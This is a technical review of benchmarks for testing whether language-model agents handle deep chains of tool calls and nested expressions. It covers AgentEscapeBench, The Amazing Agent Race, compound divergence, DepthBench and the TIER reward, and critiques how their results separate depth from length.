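An agent given only the tools it needs can work out much of the plan by seeing which outputs fit which inputs, so generators add distractors, which are tools that play no part in the solution. Maekawa and colleagues compared connected distractors, which accept a value that some required function produces, with disconnected ones, which do not. Most models performed worst with connected distractors. GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none, so a benchmark that uses only unrelated tools may barely test whether agents choose well. *ToolMATH* (2026) likewise calls for plausible distractors. The maze generator also checks that no single use of a distractor can make the maze unsolvable, so that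 a failure to recover from a detour can be attributed to the agent.

Generators also differ in how much the agent can see at the start. Maekawa and colleagues show all the functions but not the graph. Golikov and colleagues show all the problems and their dependencies but hide the inputs. In an escape-room task, using one tool can reveal others. *E-Bench* (2026) includes a task only if solving it requires interaction with the environment. Hidden information can raise a task's turn depth, but it also adds exploration, so an agent that could have used a tool's result may fail because it never found the tool.

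### Grading by answer and by step

A program can grade the final answer in the hotel task by comparing it with 55. This accepts any valid route but doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. Comparing the agent's calls with a reference solution gives more detail, but can penalise valid alternatives, such as looking up the painting before Vera's room. *TIER* raises this objection to scores based on reference paths, and notes that deeper tasks often have more valid paths.

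Other graders check what the agent achieved along the way. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes ToolSandbox, a benchmark that scores intermediate states and requires one to precede another only where the task demands it. The paper also discusses checking whether later calls use the outputs from earlier calls. In the hotel task, such a check would require the agent to get the number 12 from the register before giving it to the cabinet, but would let the agent consult the catalogue at any point before opening the safe.

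Grading each step can change the explanation of a failure. Golikov and colleagues gave three models sets of 18 linked problems that each model could reliably solve one at a time. When the prompt listed the problems in order, the first error in 78% to 100% of failed attempts came on a problem for which the model had received the correct input. The models had usually reported the earlier answers correctly and then solved the next problem incorrectly. Qwen3.8-27B did worse even on the first mathematics problem of a chain, where no earlier answer could have caused the drop. Its accuracy was 98.4% when the problem stood alone and 92.9% when 17 others followed it.

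Models made different errors on Maekawa and colleagues' tasks. They rarely called nonexistent functions or gave a function the wrong number of inputs. For every model, at least two-thirds of the faulty calls used a value the agent had not yet obtained. When each function also returned a list of all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with five required functions. The list contained no new information, so some of the failures probably came from losing track of results.

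### AgentEscapeBench

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 270 escape-room tasks built from a library of tools such as decryption, archive extraction and route finding. The generator starts with the tool that gives the final answer and keeps a list of inputs that still need a source. For each input, it either connects a tool already in the graph or adds a new one. It becomes more likely to reuse tools as the graph grows, and it never makes a connection that would create a cycle. A language model supplies starting values, and the program runs the tools to get the answer. A language model also writes a story with clues about where each result is used.

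The tasks come in five tiers, with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tools and items in the graph. There are 60 tasks in each of the first four tiers and 30 in the last. The generator sets only the size of the graph, although Guo and colleagues describe the tiers as levels of dependency depth. The longest dependency chain probably grows with the graph, but two tasks in the same tier can have different depths.

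Sixteen models attempted the tasks, but the weaker ones skipped the upper tiers. People also attempted them, with the same interface and feedback, and each task counted once towards the human score. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by people and by seven of the models.

| | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
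| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 31.7 | – |
| MiniMax-M2 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 28.3 | 5.0 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.3 | 58.3 | 16.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

Scores on the smallest tasks predict little about scores on the largest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below GPT-5.4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 in the first tier but did best in the last. Each model attempted each task only once, and the last tier had 30 tasks, so the 20-point gap between Claude and people could be due to chance. The gap between Claude and Gemini is too large to be explained that way. These models are older than the GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 that Huang and colleagues tested.

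Guo and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to agents losing track of results over long chains. In tasks with 5 nodes, most models made fewer than 9% of their dependent calls before they had all the results those calls needed. With 20 nodes, the share was 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. The values in dependent calls also came from the right earlier outputs less often in larger tasks. With 5 nodes, most models used the right outputs in 77–90% of these calls. With 20 nodes, the best model did so in 53%, and the weaker models in less than 20%.

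Those measurements support the explanation, but chaining cannot account for the whole decline. Guo and colleagues also counted how many attempts an agent needed on tools that depend on no earlier result. The efficient models needed fewer than two attempts in the smallest tasks, but every model averaged at least 2.4 in tasks with 20 nodes. The inputs for these tools are available to the agent from the start, so chaining cannot explain the extra attempts. Guo and colleagues attribute them to the larger number of possible inputs, which would also make a large task harder when no tool depends on another's result.

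Some tasks may also be shallower than their graphs. Guo and colleagues print a complete run by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task with ten tools. The final tool raises one number to the power of another and returns the remainder after dividing by a third. The first number is a greatest common divisor, which in this run is 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, the exponent does not affect the answer, and an agent could skip finding it. Two other tools return their input unchanged, one of them by converting a number from base 10 to base 10. The benchmark's final checks confirm that a task is complete and solvable, but do not test whether each tool is necessary. One example does not show how common the problem is, but two large random integers have a greatest common divisor of 1 about 61% of the time.

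### The Amazing Agent Race

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Amazing Agent Race*, first examined the reference solutions of six earlier benchmarks. The share of tasks that counted as simple chains was 100% in ToolBench, ToolHop and GAIA, 94% in TaskBench, 62% in T-Eval and 55% in NESTFUL. Average length ranged from 1.7 to about 5 steps across the benchmarks. The 100% for GAIA is an assumption, because GAIA records only the number of steps its annotators took and the researchers treated those steps as a chain. The other five benchmarks still support the main finding that most tasks were short and few required an agent to merge two branches.

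The benchmark has 1,400 tasks, 800 sequential and 600 branching. Each starts from a random Wikipedia article. The agent follows a riddle to other articles, takes facts from them, passes the facts to tools such as a map service, and combines the results into a single digit. To make a branching task, the generator inserts "diamonds" into a sequence, where the path splits into two branches that later rejoin. In one type of diamond, the agent finds a place in an article, looks up its elevation on one branch, counts nearby places of interest on the other, and combines the two numbers. The generator runs every task to compute the answer, and rejects a riddle if it names a Wikipedia article directly or implies a different answer.

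Claude Sonnet 4 in the Claude Code harness did best, getting 37.2% of sequential tasks and 35.8% of branching tasks correct. Kim and colleagues measured navigation by the share of required articles that an agent opened, and tool use by the share of tool steps for which it called all the expected tools. The table gives these percentages for GPT-5.4 in the Codex CLI harness, with the figure for sequential tasks before the slash and the figure for branching tasks after it.

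| Level | Correct answers | Articles opened | Tool steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45.0 / 26.0 | 88.7 / 76.1 | 82.8 / 86.8 |
| Medium | 39.5 / 30.0 | 71.5 / 55.5 | 73.4 / 75.5 |
| Hard | 32.5 / 31.9 | 43.8 / 32.6 | 57.4 / 64.0 |
| Extreme | 31.5 / 35.9 | 37.1 / 24.3 | 49.2 / 55.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents are good at using tools but poor at finding the right pages. For GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI, they classified 31% of sequential attempts as navigation errors and 9% as tool-use errors. On branching tasks, the figures were 47% and 4%. Most of the remaining failures were computation errors, in which the agent opened at least half the articles and completed at least half the tool steps but still gave a wrong answer.

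This split probably understates problems with tools. A failed attempt counts as a navigation error whenever the agent opened fewer than half the required articles, even if it also used tools badly. The agent also gets credit for calling the right tool with the wrong input. In one failed attempt, it opened only one of 14 required articles but got a perfect score for tool use, because it had called every expected tool, though with information from the wrong pages. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the agent passes the right result to the next step, which is the skill depth tests are meant to measure.

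Scores on branching tasks also rise with difficulty. GPT-5.4 went from 26.0% correct on easy tasks to 35.9% on extreme ones, although it opened far fewer of the required articles. Kim and colleagues attribute many of these successes to shortcuts. The riddles sometimes contain enough information for an agent to call the tools without opening the articles, and 88% of the correct answers on extreme branching tasks came from agents that had opened fewer than 30% of the required articles. Without shortcuts, overall accuracy on branching tasks would fall from about 31% to between 14% and 17%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

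Kim and colleagues argue that the shortcuts reflect real reasoning about tools, since these agents got 61% of the intermediate values right. But GPT-5.4-mini in a simpler harness, mini-swe-agent, also answered 34% of the extreme branching tasks correctly after completing only 21% of the tool steps. If some digits are more common than others among the answers, an agent that favours them could beat the 10% expected from random guessing without solving any tasks. Checking a single digit also misses some errors, because a wrong total can end in the right digit.

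Attempts in which the agent had gathered most of what it needed give better evidence about merging. When GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI opened at least 80% of the articles and completed at least 80% of the tool steps, it answered 50% of sequential tasks correctly and 32% of branching tasks. Only 60 branching attempts met both conditions, and branching tasks are longer on average (22 steps, compared with 15 for sequential tasks), so the difference may not come entirely from merging.

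### Unknown training depth

A model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to generated tasks. Maekawa and colleagues create new functions and values for every evaluation, and Kim and colleagues choose articles at random and paraphrase their titles. But a new task can still have the same structure as tasks in the model's training data.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues controlled the training of the models they tested, so success on even their largest tasks would not show that the models can handle deeper tasks than they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their test of nested function calls, where the depth of the models' training data was unknown. DepthBench uses different tools for training and testing, but this does not solve the problem because new tools can still form the same graph.

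## Keeping the test structures out of training

To test whether an agent can handle deeper tasks than it was trained on, researchers have to control the training data as well as the test. They divide the available tasks so that some property, such as a depth above three, occurs only in the test set. They call this division a split and say that the property is held out.

### What a split can hold out

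Suppose researchers train an agent to use a calendar, an address book, a map service, a route planner and a weather service. If they split the tasks at random, the test tasks mention new people and places but have the same structures as the training tasks. Success on these test tasks shows only that the agent learned the kinds of task it trained on.

Researchers could hold out longer tasks by training the agent on tasks with up to ten calls and testing it on tasks with twenty. If the extra calls are independent, success shows that the agent can keep working without forgetting or repeating calls, but not that it can pass results along a longer chain.

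A split by depth tests depth extrapolation. For example, the training set could contain chains of up to three calls, and the test set longer chains. Longer chains also contain more calls, so the training set should include flat tasks with as many calls as the test chains.

A test task can also have a new tree shape but a length and depth seen in training. The question about the drive to Ben's hotel ends by merging two branches. Another task might be to find the hotel's name, use it to get the address, and use the address to get both a weather forecast and a list of nearby restaurants. This task also takes four calls and has a depth of three, but one result is used in two later calls. If an agent trained only on the merging shape can do this task, it doesn't depend on that one arrangement of calls.

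Researchers can hold out a particular combination from training, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump twice". For example, they could train an agent on tasks where it looks up hotels only in the calendar and phone numbers only in the address book, then test whether it can find a hotel in the address book. Success is evidence of systematicity, but not of productivity, because the test tasks aren't longer or more deeply nested than the training tasks.

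Finally, the test can use tools that were not in the training tasks. Success then shows that the agent can work from a tool's description without having practised with that tool. The agent may still have seen the same dependency graphs in training.

A test can hold out several properties at once, such as tools and depth. Success on such a test is more impressive, but failure is harder to explain.

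### Compound divergence

Holding out one property can leave most of the test's structure in the training data. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much is left. It calls the basic parts of a task atoms and the combinations of those parts compounds. A good test of composition uses the same atoms as the training data, at about the same frequencies, but different compounds.

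Compound divergence measures how far the compounds differ:

compound divergence = 1 − the sum over all compounds of (p^0.1 × q^0.9)

Here p is a compound's share of all compounds in the training set and q is its share in the test set. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common.

In the lookup example, the atoms are the two sources (calendar and address book) and the two things to find (hotel and phone number). There are four compounds. Suppose they occur with these frequencies:

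| Lookup | Training share (p) | Test share (q) | p^0.1 × q^0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel in calendar | 45% | 5% | 0.062 |
| Phone number in address book | 45% | 5% | 0.062 |
| Hotel in address book | 5% | 45% | 0.361 |
| Phone number in calendar | 5% | 45% | 0.361 |

The last column adds up to about 0.85, so the compound divergence is 0.15. This is low, even though the common lookups in one set are the rare ones in the other. If the researchers removed the two rare lookups from training, leaving the other two at 50% each, the divergence would rise to 0.87. The jump comes from the small exponent on p, which Keysers and colleagues chose because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training than how often.

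Atom divergence uses the same formula with both exponents set to 0.5, which gives differences in frequency more weight. In the example, each source and each kind of information appears in half the tasks in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0.

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ, their dataset of 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who made them. One example is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The model must translate each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it combined in each one. The rules are the atoms, and the compounds are connected pieces of the graph of rule applications. They weighted the compounds to reduce double counting when a small compound nearly always appears inside the same larger one.

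An algorithm builds each split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding one question at a time. It picks questions that bring compound divergence close to a target while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The table compares simpler splits of the same data with the splits that have the highest compound divergence the algorithm reached.

| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
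|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Longer queries in the test | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Longer questions in the test | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| New query patterns in the test | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| New question patterns in the test | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Maximum compound divergence | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 |

A pattern here is what remains of a question or query after its names and properties are removed. The split by query pattern is a less strict test than it sounds. No pattern appears in both the training and test sets, but the compound divergence between them is only 0.008, because the test patterns consist almost entirely of smaller combinations that also occur in training.

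Three kinds of network trained on CFQ scored 97–99% on a random split and 15–19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11–22%. The follow-up study *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relation between compound divergence and accuracy in networks designed for compositional generalisation.

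Networks still did worse on the split with longer queries than its compound divergence predicted, and Keysers and colleagues suggest that the length itself was one reason. In a depth test, a chain of six calls can consist entirely of pairs of calls that the agent practised in chains of three. If most of the compounds counted are small, the test would have a low compound divergence but could still be difficult. Benchmarks therefore need to report the greatest depth in training as well as the compound divergence.

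Information about the test can also leak through the settings researchers choose before training, such as network size. If they pick the settings that work best on examples resembling the test, they adapt the network to one kind of new combination. Keysers and colleagues recommend choosing settings on a random split instead, and did so themselves.

### A distance between searches

Computing compound divergence requires a record of the rules that produced each example. In their study of deeper searches, Zhang and colleagues instead compare datasets by the overall structure of the searches in them. Their models play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target, such as 10 from 2, 3 and 5. Each training example is a written record of a search that tries operations, reaches dead ends and backtracks.

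They describe every search by twelve numbers:

- the maximum, average and standard deviation of its depth in the tree of possible moves
- the number of times the search mentions a position in the tree
- the shares of moves that go deeper, go back up or stay at the same level
- the number of dead ends, and their share of the positions generated
- whether the search reaches the target
- the number of multiplications and divisions, and the number of additions and subtractions

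Each search is then a point in twelve-dimensional space, and a dataset is a cloud of points. The distance between two datasets is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. Suppose maximum depth were the only statistic, and the training set had two searches, of depths 2 and 3, while the test set had two of depths 4 and 6. Moving 2 to 4 and 3 to 6 gives an average distance of 2.5. Zhang and colleagues rescale the twelve statistics before computing the distance so that those with large values do not dominate it.

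They use the distance to limit how much a model's failure rate can change between training and test data:

change in failure rate ≤ K × distance + 2ε

K is the most that the failure rate can change per unit of distance. If K were 0.1, the distance 2 and ε 0.01, the failure rate could rise by at most 22 percentage points. The paper bases K on theoretical arguments about how models represent the positions of words, not on measurements.

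The formula depends mainly on the assumption, called structural sufficiency, that the twelve statistics determine a model's failure rate on a dataset to within ε. Two sets of problems with the same search statistics would then be about equally hard, whatever numbers they contained.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the statistics whether a model would solve a problem. Given one solved and one unsolved problem, it ranked the solved one higher 93% of the time for each of the two models they checked. A classifier given only the length of the search record did so 90% and 92% of the time, and one given only the problem did so 89% and 91% of the time. They also predicted failure rates for groups of problems that differed in size and target. For the first model, predictions from the statistics were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with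 3.0 for predictions from length and 1.0 for predictions from the problem. So the statistics are related to difficulty, but on this task they added little to simpler descriptions.

The distances behaved as expected. Zhang and colleagues generated one dataset with breadth-first search, which explores every option at one level before going deeper, and another with depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end before going back. The distance between the two datasets was 2.97, compared with 0.19 between two samples of breadth-first searches. An equal mixture of the two search types was at a distance of 1.38 from the breadth-first data.

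These distances did not correspond to any difference in difficulty, because the three datasets contained the same kinds of problem and differed only in the search recorded for each, and a model is given the problem and generates its own search. One model failed on 50.2%, 49.4% and 50.0% of newly generated problems from the three datasets, although two of the datasets were 2.97 apart. This does not contradict the formula, which gives only an upper limit, but it means nobody has yet tested whether a larger distance predicts a larger loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say such a test would require datasets with different problems.

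The distance is also a poor substitute for reporting depth, because a large distance can come from more backtracking with no change in maximum depth. No recorded search in the Countdown data went beyond a depth of four. The distance also depends on the choice of statistics, and it roughly doubled when their number increased from 12 to 34. For agents, it can change with the harness. When Zhang and colleagues moved Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from one coding harness to another, every statistic of its recorded runs shifted.

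### DepthBench holds out tools

DepthBench, the benchmark in *TIER* with levels from zero to six calls, has 1,710 queries over 163 tools written by hand. At level 0, none of the available tools can answer the query, so the agent should make no call. The training set has 944 queries and the test set has 766. No tool appears in both sets, even as a distractor, and the distractors have inputs and outputs similar to those of the tools the agent needs.

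By Keysers and colleagues' measure, this is almost the reverse of a test of composition. If each tool is an atom, the two sets share no atoms, so the atom divergence is 1, above their limit of 0.02. The arrangements of calls could be identical in both sets.

Queries with several calls certainly occur in training. They make up about half of the benchmark, or around 855 queries. The published percentages are consistent with 235 of these being in the test set, which would leave about 620 in the training set, nearly two-thirds of its queries. *TIER* describes a split by tool and does not mention holding out any level. DepthBench therefore most likely tests new tools at familiar depths, although *TIER* presents it as a test of compositional generalisation.

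*TIER* notes that six-call queries contain tree shapes that no shorter query has. If the queries had been split so that training stopped at five calls, success on six-call queries would have shown that the agent could handle both a new tree shape and a greater length. Testing depth separately would also require sorting the queries by their longest chain.

### Results by reward

*TIER* uses DepthBench mainly to compare rewards, the scoring rules for reinforcement learning. One simple reward checks only the output's format and whether the final answer is correct. ToolRL, an earlier method, compares the agent's calls with a reference solution.

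The paper's own reward, also called TIER, gives up to 10 points and scales the total to between 0 and 1. A valid format earns 1 point. Correct tool names, parameters and data types earn up to 1 point each, with a quarter-point deduction for every wrong parameter or type. The agent gets 1 point if all calls run without an error and 5 if the final answer is correct. Suppose an agent chooses the right tools but gives one of them a number where it needs text, and that call fails. The agent gets 1 point for format and 2.75 for names, parameters and types, for a total of 3.75 out of 10.

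The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of calls. The first three rows show versions of Qwen3-8B that differ only in the reward used in training. The other rows show models without this training.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward | 98.0 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ToolRL | 92.2 | 90.0 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
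| TIER | 98.0 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 76.5 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, three examples | 88.2 | 85.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 | 69.6 | 57.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 98.0 | 90.1 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 60.0 |

The simple reward probably failed because it gave the model too little to learn from. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each query, and attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. If all eight have a valid format but a wrong answer, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The untrained model got no two-call queries right without examples, so this must have happened often. With the TIER reward, a nearly correct attempt scores higher than a poor one, even if both answers are wrong.

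*TIER* attributes ToolRL's low scores to its reliance on a reference solution, which penalises valid alternatives. This may be part of the cause, but one of the paper's experiments suggests it is not the main one. When the researchers used a version of the TIER reward that didn't check whether calls run, the model scored 14.7%, 20.0% and 22.2% on queries with two, three and four calls, and 0% on longer ones. These scores are almost the same as ToolRL's, although this version used no reference solutions.

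The figures for the longest queries are uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only ten five-call and ten six-call queries, so 90% would mean nine out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to nearly 100%. When the TIER reward was used with other reinforcement-learning algorithms, the score on six-call queries was 95% in one case and 70% in another.

All three versions were trained on the same queries, most of which needed several calls, but two versions still failed on nearly all the longer test queries. An agent can therefore score close to zero on multi-call tasks even after training on many of them. To interpret an agent's failure beyond its training depth, researchers first need to know whether it succeeded within that depth.

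### An unfamiliar format

Qwen3-8B correctly answered none of the two-call queries without examples and 72% with three worked examples in the prompt. Three examples are unlikely to teach a model how to combine calls in general, so it probably had much of that ability already but did not show it without examples.

DepthBench requires an unusual format in which the agent writes all the calls at once in a structured list, before seeing any results. Where a call needs an earlier result, the agent writes a placeholder such as "API_RESPONSE_0". The instructions explain this, but a model can easily make a mistake the first time it uses such a format. The examples also raised accuracy from 49% to 85% on one-call queries, which don't require combining calls.

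The examples may also have helped with composition by showing how calls fit together, which is how *TIER* explains the improvement. A test could distinguish the two explanations by using single-call examples, which show most of the format but no combination of calls.

Some of the gain from the TIER reward may likewise come from learning the format. Training Qwen3-8B on DepthBench with this reward raised its DepthBench score from 36% to 99%, but its overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which has other tools and its own scoring, rose from 64.3% to 68.9%. Most of what the model learned may therefore have been specific to DepthBench.

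(A later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which divides nested calls among several model calls, raises accuracy without any training.)

### Models with unknown training data

A split controls only the training the researchers do themselves. GPT-5 answered 95% of the five-call queries, but it may have been trained on similar chains. Qwen3-8B may have been too, and its developers released the model but not its pretraining text.

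A held-out combination is new to a network trained only on a benchmark's training set, but a model pretrained on a large share of the internet may have seen that combination many times. In that case, removing a lookup from the last few hundred training examples does little to make it unfamiliar. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

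Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing a language and explaining it in the prompt. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) uses this approach in RoboGrid, in which a model writes programs for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. The prompt contains the grammar of a small programming language with nestable loops and conditions. In the "Alien" version, meaningless strings such as "v_xkqm" replace keywords such as "loop", so the model has to work out what each one does from the grammar.

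The researchers varied the nesting limit from 2 to 20 levels and asked models to turn written instructions into programs. With a limit of 2, 42% of the programs by the model Mimo-V2-flash followed the grammar, and 39% had exactly the right structure. With a limit of 20, the figures were 10% and 0.5%. The decline does not measure the effect of depth alone, because the program generator adds whole blocks of statements at each level, so deeper programs can also be much longer.

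The direct comparison gives little support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that models rely heavily on familiar keywords. With a limit of 10 levels, Mimo-V2-flash got the structure exactly right in 10.5% of cases with ordinary keywords and 9.0% with Alien ones. If this comparison used 200 tasks per setting, as the main experiment did, the difference is three programs. Either the model barely needed the familiar words, or the tasks were too hard to show a difference.

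Requiring the exact structure may also understate what some models can do. On the Alien tasks with a limit of 10, 60.5% of GPT-5-mini's programs brought the robot to the correct final state, but only 6% had the same structure as the reference. Some of the programs that reached the correct state with a different structure may have been valid alternatives.

Nested loops and conditions are also common in ordinary code, even if its keywords differ from RoboGrid's, so a model that succeeds on a deeply nested RoboGrid program may have already seen nesting that deep in training.

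Xu and colleagues propose a test that needs no held-out combinations. They show a model every example in a small dataset and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of symbols, with each letter controlling four cells. Each position has two possible letters, which gives 16 examples. A program can give a separate rule for each letter or list all 16 answers. The score is 100 for a correct program with fully separate rules and 0 for one that lists every case. Wrong outputs lower the score.

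OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 when each controlled a square block, 27 when each controlled a column and 1 when the cells were scattered at random. Its programs reproduced nearly all the examples in every version, so the low scores came from programs that listed cases instead of using the separate rules. The four letters were equally independent in every version, but the model found the rules most reliably when they followed the order in which the grid is written. The result therefore depended on the layout of the parts, even without a split. The task also has no nesting, so it cannot test how a model handles depth.

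## Comparing flat and nested tasks of the same length

Deeper test tasks are usually longer too, so researchers separate the effects of length and depth by comparing tasks that have the same number of operations arranged differently. Here are two expressions in Boolean algebra, where 1 means true and 0 means false. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

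- Flat: ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) AND ((0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 0))
- Nested: ((((((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND 1) AND 0) OR 1) AND 1) OR 0

The flat and nested versions both have seven operations. They contain the same constants and operators in the same order, have the same number of brackets, and give the same answer, 1. Only the positions of the brackets differ. The trees have the same shapes as the balanced and one-sided sums of the numbers from 1 to 8, so the nested version has greater depth (7, compared with 3) but a lower pending load (2, compared with 4). If a model does worse on the nested version, the cause can't be the number of operations, the vocabulary, the amount of text or the pending load.

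This pair is still flawed because the last "OR 1" in the nested expression makes the running result 1 whatever came before it, so a solver can skip the first four operations. Random Boolean expressions often allow this. In a chain of seven ANDs and ORs with random constants, the result of the first operation affects the final answer only one time in 64. A generator can avoid the problem by flipping the first operation's result and keeping the expression only if the final answer changes.

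*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) describes a program that generates arithmetic problems for this kind of comparison. The program lists every expression tree with a chosen number of operations and depth, then fills in operators, variables and numbers at random. It rejects trivial steps such as X − X and X × 1.

### Reading the results as a grid

Researchers can arrange the results in a grid, with length across and depth down. Suppose they train a model on expressions with up to seven operations and a depth of up to four, then test it on four combinations of length and depth. The table gives invented scores for three simple cases.

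| | Length 7, depth 4 | Length 15, depth 4 | Length 7, depth 7 | Length 15, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length matters | 95% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Only depth matters | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| The model memorised whole patterns | 95% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If only length matters, every row of the grid has the same drop in accuracy from left to right. If only depth matters, every column has the same drop from top to bottom. A model that memorised whole patterns fails as soon as either length or depth goes beyond the training range.

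A model that does worse on both longer and deeper tasks could get scores much like those in the last row. Researchers can distinguish it from a model that memorised whole patterns by testing inside the training range. Seven two-input operations can form 68 tree shapes with a depth of four. If researchers leave 18 of these shapes out of training, a model that combines steps should solve them about as well as the other 50, while a model that memorised whole patterns should fail on them.

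Some combinations of length and depth are impossible, because depth can't exceed length. If the training expressions have at most seven operations, any expression with a depth of eight is also longer than all of them.

### Tests that change length and depth together

Many tests of nesting do not separate depth from length. *CombEval* (2026) tests models on counting problems built from a chain of operations, such as choosing some items from a set and then choosing again from the result. Each chain has one to four operations, and its depth always equals the number of operations. Accuracy falls as the chain grows, even for GPT-5.5. *CombEval* attributes this fall to depth alone, but it could equally come from length. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), which uses nested arithmetic and logic, the average text length grows exponentially with depth.

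Counting brackets can also give a misleading measure of depth. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) tests ChatGPT-5 Instant on two kinds of arithmetic problem. The "non-deep" problems add 50 shallow expressions together, and the "deep" problems are single expressions with up to seven levels of brackets. But adding 50 results takes at least six levels of addition, however they are grouped. If depth is measured by the longest chain of operations, the "non-deep" problems may be about as deep as the "deep" ones.

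Changing a task's length can also change the size of its largest single piece. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tests models that work through nested expressions piece by piece, using separate length and depth splits. The longest test expressions contained single pieces larger than any in training, which accounted for part of the drop in accuracy on the length split. The depth split changed only the number of nested pieces.

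Zhang and colleagues kept length constant in an experiment with nested plans by giving every plan 48 subgoals and 194 tokens, whatever its depth. To build each plan, the program first nested as many subgoals as the chosen depth required, then attached the rest at random without making the plan deeper.

### He's grid for Boolean expressions

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (Zhiyuan He, 2026) directly compares length and depth. The model was a small version of GPT-2 trained on Boolean expressions with at most five operators. It classified each expression as true or false without writing out any reasoning. The expressions used AND, OR and NOT in postfix notation, which puts each operator after its inputs, so "1 0 OR" means "1 OR 0".

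The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each combination of length and depth. Only the expressions of length 5 were within the training range.

| Depth | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 66 | 67 | 80 | 67 | 74 | 70 | – |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 68 | 66 | 56 | 68 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 53 | 61 | 54 | 58 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
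| 7 | – | – | 48 | 53 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 53 |

The paper summarises the grid with Pearson correlations, which are −1 when accuracy falls in a perfectly straight line and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. The correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.21 at a fixed depth, while the correlation between depth and accuracy averaged −0.92 at a fixed length. The paper concludes that depth is a far greater challenge for Transformers than length.

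### Problems with the correlations

The grid does not support that conclusion. As the length rose from five to seven, accuracy fell from 100% to 70% at depth 4 and from 98% to 57% at depth 5. These drops came with new lengths, at depths that were in the training data. Raising the depth from four to seven at length 7 lowered accuracy less, by 22 points.

The correlations hide these drops because they leave out length 5. Including it changes the correlation with length from −0.31 to −0.60 at depth 4, and from −0.18 to −0.50 at depth 5. A correlation is also a poor summary of a sudden drop followed by a plateau.

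Each correlation with depth also uses only three or four points, and it measures how consistently accuracy falls as depth increases, not how much it falls. The strongest, −0.997 at length 14, comes from accuracies of 68%, 59% and 53%.

Guessing also complicates the comparison, because a model that guesses scores 50%. Most scores at depths 6 and 7 are already close to that, so extra length can hardly lower them. The weak correlation with length at depth 6 (−0.13) is therefore poor evidence about whether length matters.

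Accuracy still fell with depth. Averaged over lengths 7 to 13, it was 71% at depth 4, 61% at depth 5, 56% at depth 6 and 52% at depth 7. If the model either solved an expression or guessed, it solved about 41%, 21%, 12% and 5% of them. The largest drop was between depths 4 and 5, which were both in the training data. So nesting made expressions longer than those in training harder, but the grid shows no unusually sharp drop beyond the greatest training depth. The grid also has no expressions with a new depth and a familiar length, because training stopped at five operators.

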